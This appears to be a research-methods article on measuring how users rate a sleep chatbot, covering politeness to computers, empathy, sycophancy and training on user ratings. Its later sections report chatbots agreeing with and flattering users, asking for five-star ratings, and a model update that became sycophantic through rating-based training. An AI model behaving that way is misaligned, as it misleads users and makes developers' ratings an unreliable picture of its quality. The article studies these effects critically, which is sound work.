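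Another option is to introduce the question with a forgiving sentence such as "Some people become fond of a chatbot and others don't." The evidence that this helps is mixed. Bursztyn and colleagues describe a study of sexual media use in which such an introduction had no overall effect but raised admissions among people who scored high on a social desirability scale. The introduction can also hint that the researcher expects fondness, so both groups should see the same sentence.

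### Asking about other people

Indirect questions let participants describe other people instead of themselves. A researcher could ask, "Out of 100 people who used this chatbot, how many would feel attached to it?" The answer might reflect the participant's own feelings, or only a stereotype that lonely people get attached to chatbots.

Bursztyn and two sets of colleagues used a better version in earlier studies of opinions on policy. They asked some people how many others would *say* they agreed with a policy, and different people how many would *truly* agree. If the same questions were asked about the chatbot, average answers of 15 and 35 would suggest that participants expect considerable concealment. A mistaken stereotype should affect both answers about equally, so it matters less than in a comparison between oneself and one's peers. The method still measures beliefs about concealment,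 which could be wrong.

### List experiments

A list experiment hides each person's answer inside a total. Half of the participants see three harmless statements and report how many are true of them, without saying which:

- I used the chatbot on a phone.
- I have kept a sleep diary.
- I drank coffee today.

The other half see the same three and a fourth, "I felt attached to the chatbot." The estimate is then:

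*share who felt attached = average count on the long list − average count on the short list*

If the averages are 1.62 and 1.40, an estimated 22% felt attached. If only 12% agree when asked directly, the researcher might conclude that nearly half of the attached people were hiding it.

But with 100 people per list and a standard deviation of 0.8 in the counts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0% to 44%. A direct question to 200 people would give an interval from about 8% to 17%. The harmless statements add so much random variation that the results don't establish that anyone hid anything. Comparing two chatbots is even less precise, because each needs its own pair of lists. A study would need roughly 3,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference in attachment.

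The totals also don't always hide people's answers. Anyone who says all four statements on the long list are true has admitted to being attached, so researchers should choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person. The method also can't correct for self-deception, because people who don't admit their attachment to themselves won't count the fourth statement as true.

List experiments usually produce higher estimates of sensitive behaviour than direct questions do, which researchers often take as a sign of honesty. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that compared the results with individual records, and in both the list was less accurate. In the study of Ugandan firms, about 18% of the admissions of tax evasion from the list were false, compared with 5% of those from the direct question. Many respondents had apparently misunderstood the task. In the other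 study, on voting, people seem to have given a plausible number without really counting.

Randomised response has similar problems. Participants privately flip a coin to determine whether they answer truthfully or say "yes" regardless. In one set of experiments, more than 79% said they had understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the method to keep their answers anonymous. Neither technique seems worth the trouble for a question as mild as attachment to a sleep chatbot.

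### Correcting with a social desirability scale

Some researchers give participants a social desirability scale and use the scores to adjust their other ratings. The adjustment requires a scale that measures the tendency to give socially desirable answers well. In an experiment at a German military university, 107 students talked with a humanoid robot and answered 16 items from the SES-17. Cronbach's alpha was 0.32, and dropping an item raised it only to 0.43, although the scale's developers had reported good reliability. The students were similar in age and background, so they may have differed little in this tendency.

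If 0.32 is the reliability of the scores, about two thirds of their variation was random error. Suppose the true tendency to give desirable answers correlates at 0.30 with ratings of attachment, and so accounts for 9% of the variation in those ratings. The measured scores would then correlate with the ratings at only about 0.17 and account for 3%. Adjusting for the scores would leave about two thirds of the bias in place, though a reader might assume the researcher had removed it.

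A reliable scale would have a different weakness, because some people who deny gossiping really don't gossip. They may also be kinder than average and warm to a chatbot more easily. If so, adjusting ratings for scale scores would remove a real difference between people along with the bias.

Random assignment already makes the two groups roughly equal in this trait, so adjusting for it barely changes the average gap in attachment between them. The scale is more useful for checking whether that gap is smaller among high scorers, as it would be if they hid more of what they felt. But the scale's alpha is only 0.32, so even a large difference between high and low scorers would be easy to miss.

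## Whether people are polite to the system that questions them

A sleep chatbot could end each conversation by asking, "How helpful was I tonight?" Voice assistants already ask users for ratings this way, and it spares the researcher a separate questionnaire. But a user who found the advice useless might not want to say so to the chatbot that gave it. This reluctance is called politeness bias, and it can affect people who have nothing embarrassing to hide.

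Reeves and Nass (1996) used their own book to illustrate how people are polite when someone asks for an opinion of their own work. If either of them phoned a reader to ask about the book, the reader would probably say it was fine, but might give a different caller a less positive answer. Reeves and Nass claimed that people are polite to computers in the same way.

### The 1999 experiment

The best-known evidence comes from Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, who ran two experiments with 30 people each. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, later repeated the text-based one from the original scripts, so its procedure is well documented. Each participant, a Stanford student, went through four steps:

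1. **Tutoring.** The computer showed 20 facts about American culture, and the student marked how much they already knew about each. Students believed that the computer was choosing from 1,000 facts to suit their knowledge, but everyone saw the same 20.
2. **Test.** The computer asked 12 multiple-choice questions. Students believed that each had a correct answer, which wasn't true.
3. **Scoring.** The computer told every student that they had got eight answers right, and it praised its own teaching as it went through them. One message ended, "Therefore, this computer performed extremely well." The praise left no doubt about what a polite answer would be.
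4. **Evaluation.** The student rated how well 21 adjectives, such as "helpful", "friendly" and "accurate", described the sessions. Ten students did this on the same computer, ten on an identical computer elsewhere and ten on paper.

People rated a computer 5.6 on average on a 10-point index when they answered on that computer, and 4.5 when they answered on another one. The reported statistics imply a d of about 1.6, four times the effect in the invented sleep study. Ratings given on paper were also lower than those given on the same computer. The second experiment used computers with voices and found the same pattern. Effect sizes across both experiments ranged from 1.07 to 2.06.

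Answers also varied less among students who answered on the same computer, with an average standard deviation per item of 2.0, compared with 2.5 among those who used the other computer. Nass, Moon and Carney had predicted this, reasoning that students with different opinions would give the same polite answer.

With only ten people per group, these figures are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around the d of 1.6 runs from about 0.6 to 2.6. In a study of this size, an observed d must reach about 0.94 to be significant. If the true effect were 0.2, the experiment would have had about a 7% chance of a significant result, and any such result would have been at least about 4.7 times the true effect. The survey researchers Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger criticised the small student sample and the laboratory setting.

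Students who changed computers also spent time moving away from the screen where the praise had appeared. They may have rated the tutor lower because they remembered less of the praise, rather than because the questions came from a different computer.

In the debriefing, the students all said that they would have given the same answers elsewhere and saw no need to be courteous to a computer. This doesn't settle whether they were polite, because people would say the same thing if they had been polite automatically without noticing it or if they hadn't been polite at all.

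### Computers as social actors

Nass and his colleagues explained the result with the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory, which holds that people automatically apply the rules of human conversation to computers. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) called this behaviour mindless, meaning that it doesn't depend on a belief that the machine has feelings. Reeves and Nass argued from evolution that, for nearly all of human history, only living creatures, mostly people, showed rich social behaviour, so the brain had no need for a separate way of responding to machines.

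The computer in the text experiment had no face or voice, called itself "this computer" and never said "I". If people were polite even to that, they should certainly be polite to a modern chatbot. Reeves and Nass also claimed that every group they had tested responded this way, regardless of knowledge or experience. If so, the effect should still appear today with an ordinary desktop computer, which makes the theory easy to test.

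Tourangeau (2001) described the theory to other survey researchers. If people react to a computer interface as they would to a person, an on-screen questionnaire could lose some of its advantage in candour.

People might also be polite to a computer because they are thinking of its programmer. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, gave everyone the same interaction but told some participants that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmer. According to Schneider (2022), in *Voice Assistants are Social Actors*, participants firmly denied that they had been addressing the programmer. In a later robot experiment, though, people rated how much they had thought of "the human behind the machine" at an average of 3.3 out of 5. Some ratings of a chatbot could therefore reflect politeness towards its makers.

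People may treat computers socially, but probably less so than they treat other people. Shechtman and Horowitz had participants hold a typed conversation with a computer that gave scripted replies. Those who believed the replies came from a person in the next room showed more social behaviour. People are therefore likely to give kinder answers when a research assistant asks "How did you like our chatbot?" than when the chatbot asks.

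### Later tests

Hoffmann and colleagues replaced the computer with a life-sized virtual man called Max and tested 63 people. They rated him when he asked them to, on paper in the same room, or on paper outside it. The only significant difference on the four rating scales was that people rated Max as more competent when he asked than on paper in the same room (d = 0.66). If the eight comparisons, two on each scale, were independent and politeness had no effect, at least one would still be significant about a third of the time.

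In a study of 72 people, Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula varied both the computer and the website used to collect the rating. Changing the computer made no clear difference, but changing the website did (d = 0.49, 95% CI 0.02 to 0.96). If that result holds, people are polite to whatever they think they have been dealing with, which on the web is the site rather than the computer.

Carolus and colleagues repeated the tutoring experiment on smartphones with 108 people. Ratings were almost the same whether people gave them on the tutoring phone or on a second, unfamiliar phone. They were lower when people answered on their own phones (d = 0.57). The researchers had expected this because they thought people feel closer to their own phones and answer more honestly on them. But holding a familiar phone may also have made the tutoring phone seem worse by comparison, which could lower ratings even if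 politeness played no part.

In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply* (Goldstein et al., 2002), 25 people tried out a handheld computer or smartphone and then wrote down what they liked and disliked about it. They listed more dislikes and fewer likes if the device was still in the room, the opposite of what politeness would predict. This is weak evidence against the theory that people are polite to computers, because the device didn't ask for the evaluation, and seeing it may just have reminded people of its faults.

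FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt, a robot experiment by Leichtmann and Nitsch, and records it as failed. The 107 students each talked for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Then either Pepper, another robot or a tablet read out the rating questions. Everyone heard the questions in a computer voice and answered aloud, so the comparison is cleaner than one between speech and paper.

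Pepper's likability averaged 3.05 out of 5 when Pepper asked the questions, 2.78 when the other robot did and 3.09 when the tablet did. None of the differences was significant. Calling the result a failure is somewhat harsh, because the confidence interval for the gap between the two robots (d = 0.41) runs from −0.07 to 0.88, so a sizeable effect is still possible. The tablet result is harder to reconcile with the theory. Students felt more strongly that someone was with them when Pepper asked than when the tablet did (d = 0.72), but they didn't rate Pepper any more kindly.

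Three large studies by Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger also count against the theory. They found that adding voices or pictures to automated surveys had almost no effect on how people described themselves. However, they did not measure how people rated the system.

### Smart speakers

The most favourable recent evidence comes from Schneider's experiment with an Amazon Echo. The speaker asked 100 students 25 questions about university life, gave them feedback and then asked for 12 ratings aloud, including "How polite was I?" Afterwards, the students rated the same 12 items again in an online questionnaire on a desktop computer.

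Friendliness ratings were about 0.4 points higher on the 7-point scale when the speaker asked for them (d of about 0.46, calculated from the reported means and standard deviations). Competence ratings were practically the same either way. This makes some sense, because calling someone unfriendly to their face is ruder than doubting their knowledge, but it doesn't match the experiment with Max, in which only competence ratings differed.

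The design can't show that politeness caused the difference. Every student answered the speaker first and the computer second, so their opinions may have become less favorable in between. They also spoke one set of answers and typed the other. Speaking itself seems to have changed the answers. Competence ratings varied less when students gave them aloud, though the average hardly changed. People may avoid extreme numbers when they say them aloud. If so, the narrower spread that Nass, Moon and Carney treated as a sign of white lies can have other causes.

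Schneider found a weaker form of the same bias in a second experiment. Reversing the order for half of the participants and having the desktop computer read its questions aloud would have made both results much more convincing.

### The direct replication

Heyselaar ran the closest repeat of the original in 2022, with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands. They went through the same tutoring and test, and the tutor again praised itself. They then rated the tutor on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room. Both groups averaged 5.7, with an effect size (d) of −0.03. Answers varied about equally in the two groups, with average standard deviations of 2.2 and 2.1.

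The confidence interval for this result runs from about −0.37 to 0.31, which excludes an effect close to the original size but not a small one. The table compares the experiments, and a positive d means that people gave higher ratings when the system asked about itself. The figures for Schneider's experiment and the 1999 experiment are calculated from the reported results.

| Experiment | System | People | Who or what asked instead | d |
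|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nass, Moon and Carney, text version | Desktop computer | 30 | Identical computer | 1.6 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Virtual agent | 63 | Paper, same room | 0.66 (competence only) |
| Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula | Website | 72 | Different website | 0.49 |
| Carolus and colleagues | Smartphone | 108 | Second phone | 0.02 |
| Carolus and colleagues | Smartphone | 108 | Participant's own phone | 0.57 |
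| Leichtmann and Nitsch | Robot | 107 | Second robot | 0.41 (likability), 0.07 (quality of interaction) |
| Leichtmann and Nitsch | Robot | 107 | Tablet | −0.06 (likability), −0.38 (quality of interaction) |
| Schneider | Smart speaker | 100 | Desktop computer | 0.46 (friendliness), about 0 (competence) |
| Heyselaar | Desktop computer | 132 | Identical computer | −0.03 |

Three of the later experiments compared two devices of the same general kind (two phones, two robots or two desktop computers). Their average effect, weighted by sample size, is about 0.05, with a confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.3. In the sleep study, an effect of 0.05 would equal 0.06 points on the 7-point scale, and 0.3 would equal nearly 0.4 points. The larger effects in the table mostly come from comparisons in which something else also changed, such as a switch from speech to typing or from a borrowed phone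 to the participant's own.

### Why the effect disappeared

The simplest explanation is that the original result was a false positive or a large overestimate, and an overestimate is more plausible. A true effect of 0.2 or 0.3 would fit most of the later results, and an experiment with a group of ten could detect an effect that small only by overestimating it. A false positive seems unlikely because chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the text experiment only about three times in a thousand, and the voice experiment found the same pattern. Two false positives in a row would be plausible only if the researchers had also run unsuccessful versions or tried several analyses, and there is no direct evidence of either.

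Heyselaar instead favors the explanation that the effect wears off as a technology becomes familiar. In the early 1990s, students used computers mostly for email and word processing, and a computer that taught them and commented on its own work was a novelty. Longer studies show enthusiasm fading. For example, people who talked with a chatbot repeatedly over three weeks found it less likable with each conversation.

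The excitement of a new machine should raise its ratings wherever people fill in the form. To explain the 1999 result, novelty would have to make people more polite when the machine itself asks. The robot experiment counts against this. Only five of the 107 students had taken part in a robot experiment before, so Pepper was probably new to nearly all of them, yet they didn't rate it clearly higher when Pepper asked. The smart speaker result fits the novelty explanation better, since half of those students had never used a voice assistant. Schneider did not report whether the bias was larger among those first-time users.

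Heyselaar also suggests that people may now assume all devices are connected. Someone who thinks the first computer can read what they type on the second would be polite on both. The ratings on the two computers would then show no difference, even if they were all too high.

Between the two studies, the average rating on the same computer barely changed, from 5.6 to 5.7, while the average on the other computer rose from 4.5 to 5.7. This fits the connection explanation. If people had stopped being polite, ratings on the same computer should have fallen towards 4.5. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because the students came from different countries and the studies were almost three decades apart. Heyselaar also describes a 9-point rating scale, while the original had ten points. The Dutch students may also have sincerely thought the tutor was fairly good.

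A group that rated the computer on paper would have helped test the connection explanation, since people don't expect paper to transmit their answers. Heyselaar left that group out because paper and screens differ in other ways. Other experiments offer little support for the explanation. Ratings of Max on paper outside the room were not clearly lower than those Max collected, and people gave harsher ratings on their own smartphones, even though these are as connected as any device.

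It seems most likely that politeness toward the system has a small effect when people read its questions as text on an ordinary screen, and that the first experiments greatly exaggerated this effect. There is too little evidence to say whether the same is true of systems that speak.

### What this means for a chatbot that says "I"

Each explanation leads to a different expectation for the sleep chatbot. If the effect was always close to zero, ratings should be about the same whether people give them to the chatbot or on a web form. If novelty caused it, the bias should be small among people who use chatbots every day and larger among first-time users or when the chatbot has a new feature, such as a realistic voice. If people assume that the form is connected to the chatbot, ratings could be equally inflated in both. Moving the questions to a form would then help only if participants also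 believed that neither the chatbot nor the company behind it would ever see their answers.

The original theory predicts a larger bias than in 1999, because a chatbot shows many more signs of being a social partner. It says "I", responds to what the user has just written and fills a role people associate with a counsellor. Experiments with robots and virtual agents suggest that adding such signs doesn't reliably increase politeness, but those systems followed fixed scripts and most of the conversations were short. An hour of sympathetic conversation about someone's insomnia might create a stronger sense of obligation than a 90-second conversation about wall colour.

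People may feel less obliged to a machine. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), a study of interviews led by a multimodal language model, participants reported feeling less need to elaborate on their answers. But this doesn't mean they were more willing to give harsh answers.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to rate a large language model either when it asks them or on a separate form, so any estimate for chatbots is an extrapolation from older systems. For typed conversations, 0 to 0.3 seems a reasonable range.

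### High ratings for an AI interviewer

Researchers do collect ratings of language models that ask questions, but usually for other purposes. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026), a model interviewed people in Germany about migration for about ten minutes, by voice or typed chat. The participants then answered a standard survey on the same subject and rated both experiences. They rated the AI interviewer above the midpoint of the scale for being polite, motivating, clear and impartial, and, by a smaller margin, compassionate.

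The study found that people who complete an AI interview describe it favourably in an ordinary survey form. It couldn't measure how much of that favour is courtesy, because it had no comparison group in which the interviewer itself asked for the ratings.

The ratings also come from only 571 of the 1,039 people assigned to an interview. About a quarter are missing because their interview and survey records couldn't be matched, which probably had little to do with their opinions. Another 200 or so didn't finish the interview, and most of them had been required to use voice. If those who finished gave an average rating of 5 on a 7-point scale, and those who didn't finish would have given 3, the combined average would be about 4.5, which is half as far above the midpoint of 4.

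Participants found the AI interview more motivating than the standard survey and said that it captured their views better. They rated both experiences in a standard survey form, so if people are polite to whatever is questioning them, the bias should have favoured the standard survey. Politeness to the questioner is therefore unlikely to explain the AI's advantage. General goodwill towards the AI could still have contributed, as could a belief that the interviewer and the form were one system, since the chat window was embedded in the survey website.

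Despite these ratings, many participants said they would prefer the standard survey next time. They may have rated the interviewer generously but stated their preference honestly. Wuttke and colleagues suggest instead that typing long answers is tiring, in which case participants could have sincerely found the interviewer polite and still preferred the survey. Answers in the chat grew shorter after about the tenth exchange, and people who had chosen to speak strongly preferred the AI interview.

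### Who should ask for the ratings

The safest choice is a separate questionnaire that clearly comes from the researcher. It should open on its own page, without the chatbot's name, picture or colours, and ask about "the chatbot you have just used" instead of "me". If people direct their politeness at a website more than at a machine, as Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula's results suggest, changing the questionnaire's look may matter more than moving it to another computer. The researcher can also tell participants that the chatbot won't receive their answers, if this is true. These steps take very little effort, so they are worth taking even though the bias is probably small.

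Politeness effects matter most when the chatbots being compared differ in warmth. If each chatbot asks users to rate it, they may be more courteous to an empathetic version than to a neutral one. With a separate form, both groups answer to the same questioner.

A language model is also an unreliable interviewer. The one in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* was told to ask one question at a time, but it asked two or more in 28.7% of the turns that contained a question, and participants often answered only the first. About a third of its turns acknowledged or restated what people had said. If a chatbot replies "I'm so glad!" when someone gives a 7 for warmth, that reply can influence the person's next rating.

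Developers who need ratings inside the chat can show fixed questions with buttons, so that the model doesn't write the questions or react to the answers. They should use identical wording in every version and avoid comparing these ratings with those from a separate form. They can estimate how much politeness raises the ratings by randomly sending half of each version's users to the form, although detecting a small difference takes a large sample. Developers shouldn't ask for ratings in person, because people are likely to be more polite to them than to the chatbot.

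## How the chatbot's own conduct changes the answers

A separate questionnaire keeps the chatbot from asking the rating questions itself, but the chatbot might still raise its score during the conversation beforehand by being kind to the user, agreeing with them, confiding in them, praising itself or asking for a good rating.

A chatbot's conduct can change the user's experience or only the rating they give. Researchers can get some idea of which has happened by changing when the chatbot makes a kind remark. A remark at the start can affect everything that follows, while the same remark just before the questionnaire has little conversation left to affect. If it raises ratings equally in both positions, it probably affects mostly the rating itself, although a kind last line may also improve how people remember the rest of the conversation.

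### Empathetic and neutral chatbots

Empathetic wording often makes a chatbot seem warmer, but there is much less evidence that people trust it more. In Seitz's chest-pain study, the control chatbot averaged 4.22 for warmth and the three empathetic ones between 4.78 and 4.94. Trust did not differ detectably among the four chatbots.

Seitz's explanation is that empathy also made the chatbot seem less authentic. The authenticity questions covered whether it was faking its identity or its behaviour to please users. On these, the control averaged 5.45 and the chatbot that claimed to understand the user's concerns averaged 4.42. In Seitz's statistical model, each extra point of warmth was associated with 0.36 points more trust, and each extra point of authenticity with 0.28 more. The chatbot that claimed understanding therefore gained about 0.24 points of trust through warmth (0.68 × 0.36) and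 lost about 0.29 through authenticity (1.02 × 0.28).

A second study, with 345 people, gave the chatbot a name and a photo of a physician. Empathy again raised ratings of warmth but not trust. In a third, 361 people watched a video of a patient exchanging messages with a human physician. Kind sentences didn't make the physician seem less authentic, yet trust didn't rise. This counts somewhat against Seitz's explanation, because there was no loss of authenticity to cancel the gain from warmth. By the same calculation, trust should have risen by about 0.25 points, though a study of this size could easily miss so small a rise. Warmth may also produce less trust than the model predicts, since the two ratings may be linked partly because people gave both in the same questionnaire.

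Brunswicker, Rashidian and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Empathy in Conversational AI*, asked 277 people to imagine being a tenant in a dispute over a deposit. The empathetic version of the legal chatbot said "you" instead of "the tenant", suggested thinking the problem through together and told users that it cared about them. Half of the participants read a version of the story written to make them angry. Among the others, trust scores averaged 17.6 for the empathetic chatbot and 15.6 for the plain one (d ≈ 0.54, calculated from the reported figures). Among the angry participants, the averages were 15.2 and 15.7. With both groups combined, the difference is about 0.2 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

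Angry participants gave their highest average trust score, 16.8, to a page of frequently asked questions. Someone furious with a landlord may find "we truly care about you" dismissive. But the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which groups used which chatbot, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Personal wording can make a chatbot seem more human without making it clearly more likeable. Vanderlyn, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *It seemed like an annoying woman*, gave 127 people the same information about exam registration in one of three styles. Both personal styles seemed more human than the impersonal one, but only the empathetic style was clearly more likeable. The other personal style included lines such as "You have to pay attention to registration deadlines!", and seven people complained that it was harsh or rude.

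*Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) repeated a 2019 experiment on "conversational human voice", a personal and informal way of writing. The style again increased social presence, but its effects were generally smaller than in the original, and it had no significant overall effect on warmth or competence. People who use fluent chatbots every day may no longer find a friendly one remarkable. The original experiment could also have overestimated the effect.

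The largest differences in trust come from competence. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, researchers instructed a chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and competence to 58 people, and of cognitive empathy (recognising what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) to another 57. The table gives the change in points on a 7-point scale between the minimal and maximal versions.

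| Quality | Trust | Human-likeness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.31 | No clear effect | 3.02 |
| Warmth | 0.60 | 1.31 | 0.53 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| Affective empathy | No clear effect | 0.49 | No clear effect |

Most of the gain from warmth and empathy came between the minimal and medium versions. A chatbot told to show minimal warmth may seem cold, so some of the gain could come from removing that coldness. Cognitive empathy might have raised trust for a good reason, since a chatbot that works out what is bothering someone can give more relevant advice. Each participant also saw nine versions, so it was fairly easy to tell what the researchers were varying. These results suggest that the d of 0.40 in the invented sleep study is too high for kind wording alone.

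### Warmth that spreads to other judgements

People may rate a warm chatbot as more useful because of the halo effect, in which an overall impression of someone influences judgements of their particular qualities. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 students a videotaped interview with a Belgian instructor who spoke English with an accent. Half saw him act warmly and half saw him act coldly. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating (d of about 0.9, calculated from the reported statistics). About half liked his accent in the warm version, but very few did in the cold one.

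Another 34 students watched the tapes without sound and rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions. His smiles or frowns therefore don't explain the original difference, although silent tapes can't show whether his accent changed.

Most participants denied that liking the instructor had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version believed the reverse, that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them like him less. The halo effect therefore seems to change what people think, not just what they report. Asking users whether a chatbot's kindness influenced them is unlikely to reveal the influence. Only seven participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) explicitly mentioned warmth in their comments, and four of them saw it as a fault. One of the four objected that the chatbot was often wrong but always cheerful.

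Similar effects appear with language models. In *Rel-A.I* (2024), simple greetings made a model seem more competent as well as warmer. But when a chatbot generates its own replies, changing its manner may also change its advice. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training also makes models more sycophantic. A warm sleep chatbot could therefore give worse advice than a neutral one but be rated equally useful, and the equal ratings would hide the halo effect.

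People can also judge a chatbot's different qualities separately. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 391 people discuss a personal situation with either a chatbot that agreed with them or one that stayed impartial. Both chatbots had the same instructions about tone. The agreeable chatbot scored higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for esteem support, which includes recognising someone's strengths (d = 0.73). For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was only 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.27. A strong general halo effect would have raised all of these ratings.

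The researcher could test for a halo effect in the sleep study by putting the same paragraph about caffeine into both versions of the chatbot and asking users how clear it was. If users of the empathetic version rate it as clearer, the chatbot's manner has influenced their judgement of identical text.

### Agreement and flattery

Agreement seems to affect ratings more consistently than kind wording does. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. People whose chatbot took their side rated its answers 0.46 points higher in quality on a 7-point scale and trusted it more. Both differences have a d of about 0.3, calculated from the reported confidence intervals.

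Participants whose chatbot agreed with them also became more convinced that they had been in the right, by 1.03 points (d of about 0.6), and less willing to apologise or make amends. The chatbot's agreement therefore changed people's opinions of themselves about twice as much as their opinions of the chatbot. This is good evidence that the agreement changed people's experience of the conversation, because courtesy might lead someone to rate a chatbot generously but is no reason to think better of one's own part in a quarrel. The effect also appeared in participants' letters to the other person, where about 75% of those whose chatbot had disapproved apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose chatbot had agreed.

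In another experiment, with 804 people and imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues varied agreement and tone separately. A warm, human-like tone had almost no effect on ratings of the chatbot and no detectable effect on people's judgement of the conflict. A difference in ratings between an empathetic and a neutral chatbot may therefore partly reflect how often each agrees with its users. If a user of the sleep chatbot insists that late-night scrolling isn't the problem, the empathetic version might reply, "You know your own body best", while the neutral one explains that screens can delay sleep. If the two versions differed in agreement as much as those in the live experiment, agreement alone could account for about three quarters of the study's d of 0.40. The researcher can check by having people who don't know the hypothesis count how often each version agrees with its users.

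The size of the effect depends on which chatbot the agreeable one is compared with. Cheng and colleagues compared it with one that disapproved, so some of the gap may come from annoyance at being criticised. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by using an impartial chatbot, and people still preferred agreement. When 500 people tried an agreeable, an impartial and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one, and those who did were more likely to say that it understood them best. In a three-week study with 1,364 people, some of whom used no chatbot, the feeling of being understood grew over time, fastest with the agreeable version. This growth suggests that the ratings did not reflect only novelty, which should have worn off.

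Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared a model's default behaviour with three other versions, one that put accuracy ahead of agreement and two that were more sycophantic. When simulated users repeatedly pushed for wrong answers, the accuracy-first version ended with 82% correct, the default with 60% and the most sycophantic with 9%. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. They rated the accuracy-first version below the default by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust, on 5-point scales.

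Extra sycophancy brought no detectable gain over the default. The default already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one test and averaged 4.41 for satisfaction, leaving little room for improvement. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that participants may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone rather than its disagreement. In a separate study, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from the same four versions, and the quality of the finished emails didn't differ detectably between versions.

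People notice sycophancy when a questionnaire asks about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants easily distinguished highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones (d = 2.32). When it doesn't ask, they may mistake agreement for fairness. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments with 3,285 people, participants considered agreeable chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. One-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. A chatbot that validated users but gave balanced facts might therefore get high ratings without distorting their views.

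People can also rate a chatbot lower and still be influenced by it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, warnings about sycophancy slightly lowered trust but had no reliable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair a conflict. A researcher who looked only at trust might conclude that the warnings had protected people.

Sycophantic advice doesn't always entrench people's views. Human Progress quotes the abstract of a study in which 1,500 people made decisions with advice from a measurably sycophantic model. On average, the advice moved them away from their initial leanings. Even slanted advice may raise a point that someone hadn't considered.

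### Confidences, boasts and requests for stars

A chatbot might respond to a user's story about insomnia by saying that it finds the nights long too. There is little direct evidence on how this kind of returned self-disclosure affects ratings. In Kang and Morie's study, an animated character's confessions seemed to make some people more candid, and Kleinert and colleagues found that people who wrote more felt closer to their partner. Returned disclosure could therefore deepen the conversation and create real closeness, but it could also make users feel they owe the chatbot a kind rating.

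The transcripts would help separate these explanations. If users write longer and more personal messages after the disclosure, the conversation has changed. If their messages stay the same and closeness ratings rise only when the disclosure comes just before the questionnaire, a sense of obligation is the more likely explanation.

A chatbot that complains of long nights is also claiming to have feelings. Seitz's results suggest that such claims change how people experience the chatbot, making it seem both warmer and less genuine. Participants who were only being polite would probably not have called it fake. Offers of help, such as "I will give my best to help you", reduced authenticity less, lowering it by 0.54 points in the first study and having no clear effect in the second. A researcher who measures warmth but not authenticity would miss this difference.

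It is harder to tell how a chatbot's claims about its own competence affect ratings. In the 1999 politeness experiment and its 2022 repeat, the computer praised its own teaching to everyone, so neither study shows what the praise added. A claim such as "My advice comes from the latest sleep research" could change how people read the advice, or it could just suggest a rating to someone who has no opinion. A researcher could test this by varying the claim and the accuracy of the advice separately. People would then rate some qualities they can check for themselves, such as whether the chatbot answered their question, and others they can't, such as whether the research is sound. If the claim raises only the ratings of qualities they can't check, they are probably using it as evidence, which is reasonable if the claim is true.

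A request such as "If I helped, please give me five stars" comes after the advice, so it should mainly change the rating people report, rather than what they think of the advice. Randomly assigning which users see the request is enough to measure its effect, because the conversations are alike up to that point. Winichakul and colleagues found that asking online participants for a favour had little effect, but their request came from researchers. A chatbot that has just helped someone for ten minutes may get a higher rating by asking, or it may seem pushy and get a lower one.

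### Training on user ratings

Biases that distort ratings in an experiment can also shape a chatbot's behavior when developers train it on ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second program learns to predict their preferences. The developer then adjusts the model to produce answers that the program scores higher. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) attributes chatbots' agreeableness partly to this kind of training.

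When developers select answers by their ratings, a modest bias can account for a large share of the apparent improvement. Suppose answers to the same question differ in quality with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and in how much they flatter the rater with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the two are unrelated and add up to the rating, ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5. Choosing the highest-rated of ten answers then raises the rating by about 0.77 points on average. Better quality accounts for 0.49 of those points and flattery for 0.28, more than a third, but the developer sees only the total.

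On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. In its account of 2 May, OpenAI said that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that this had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

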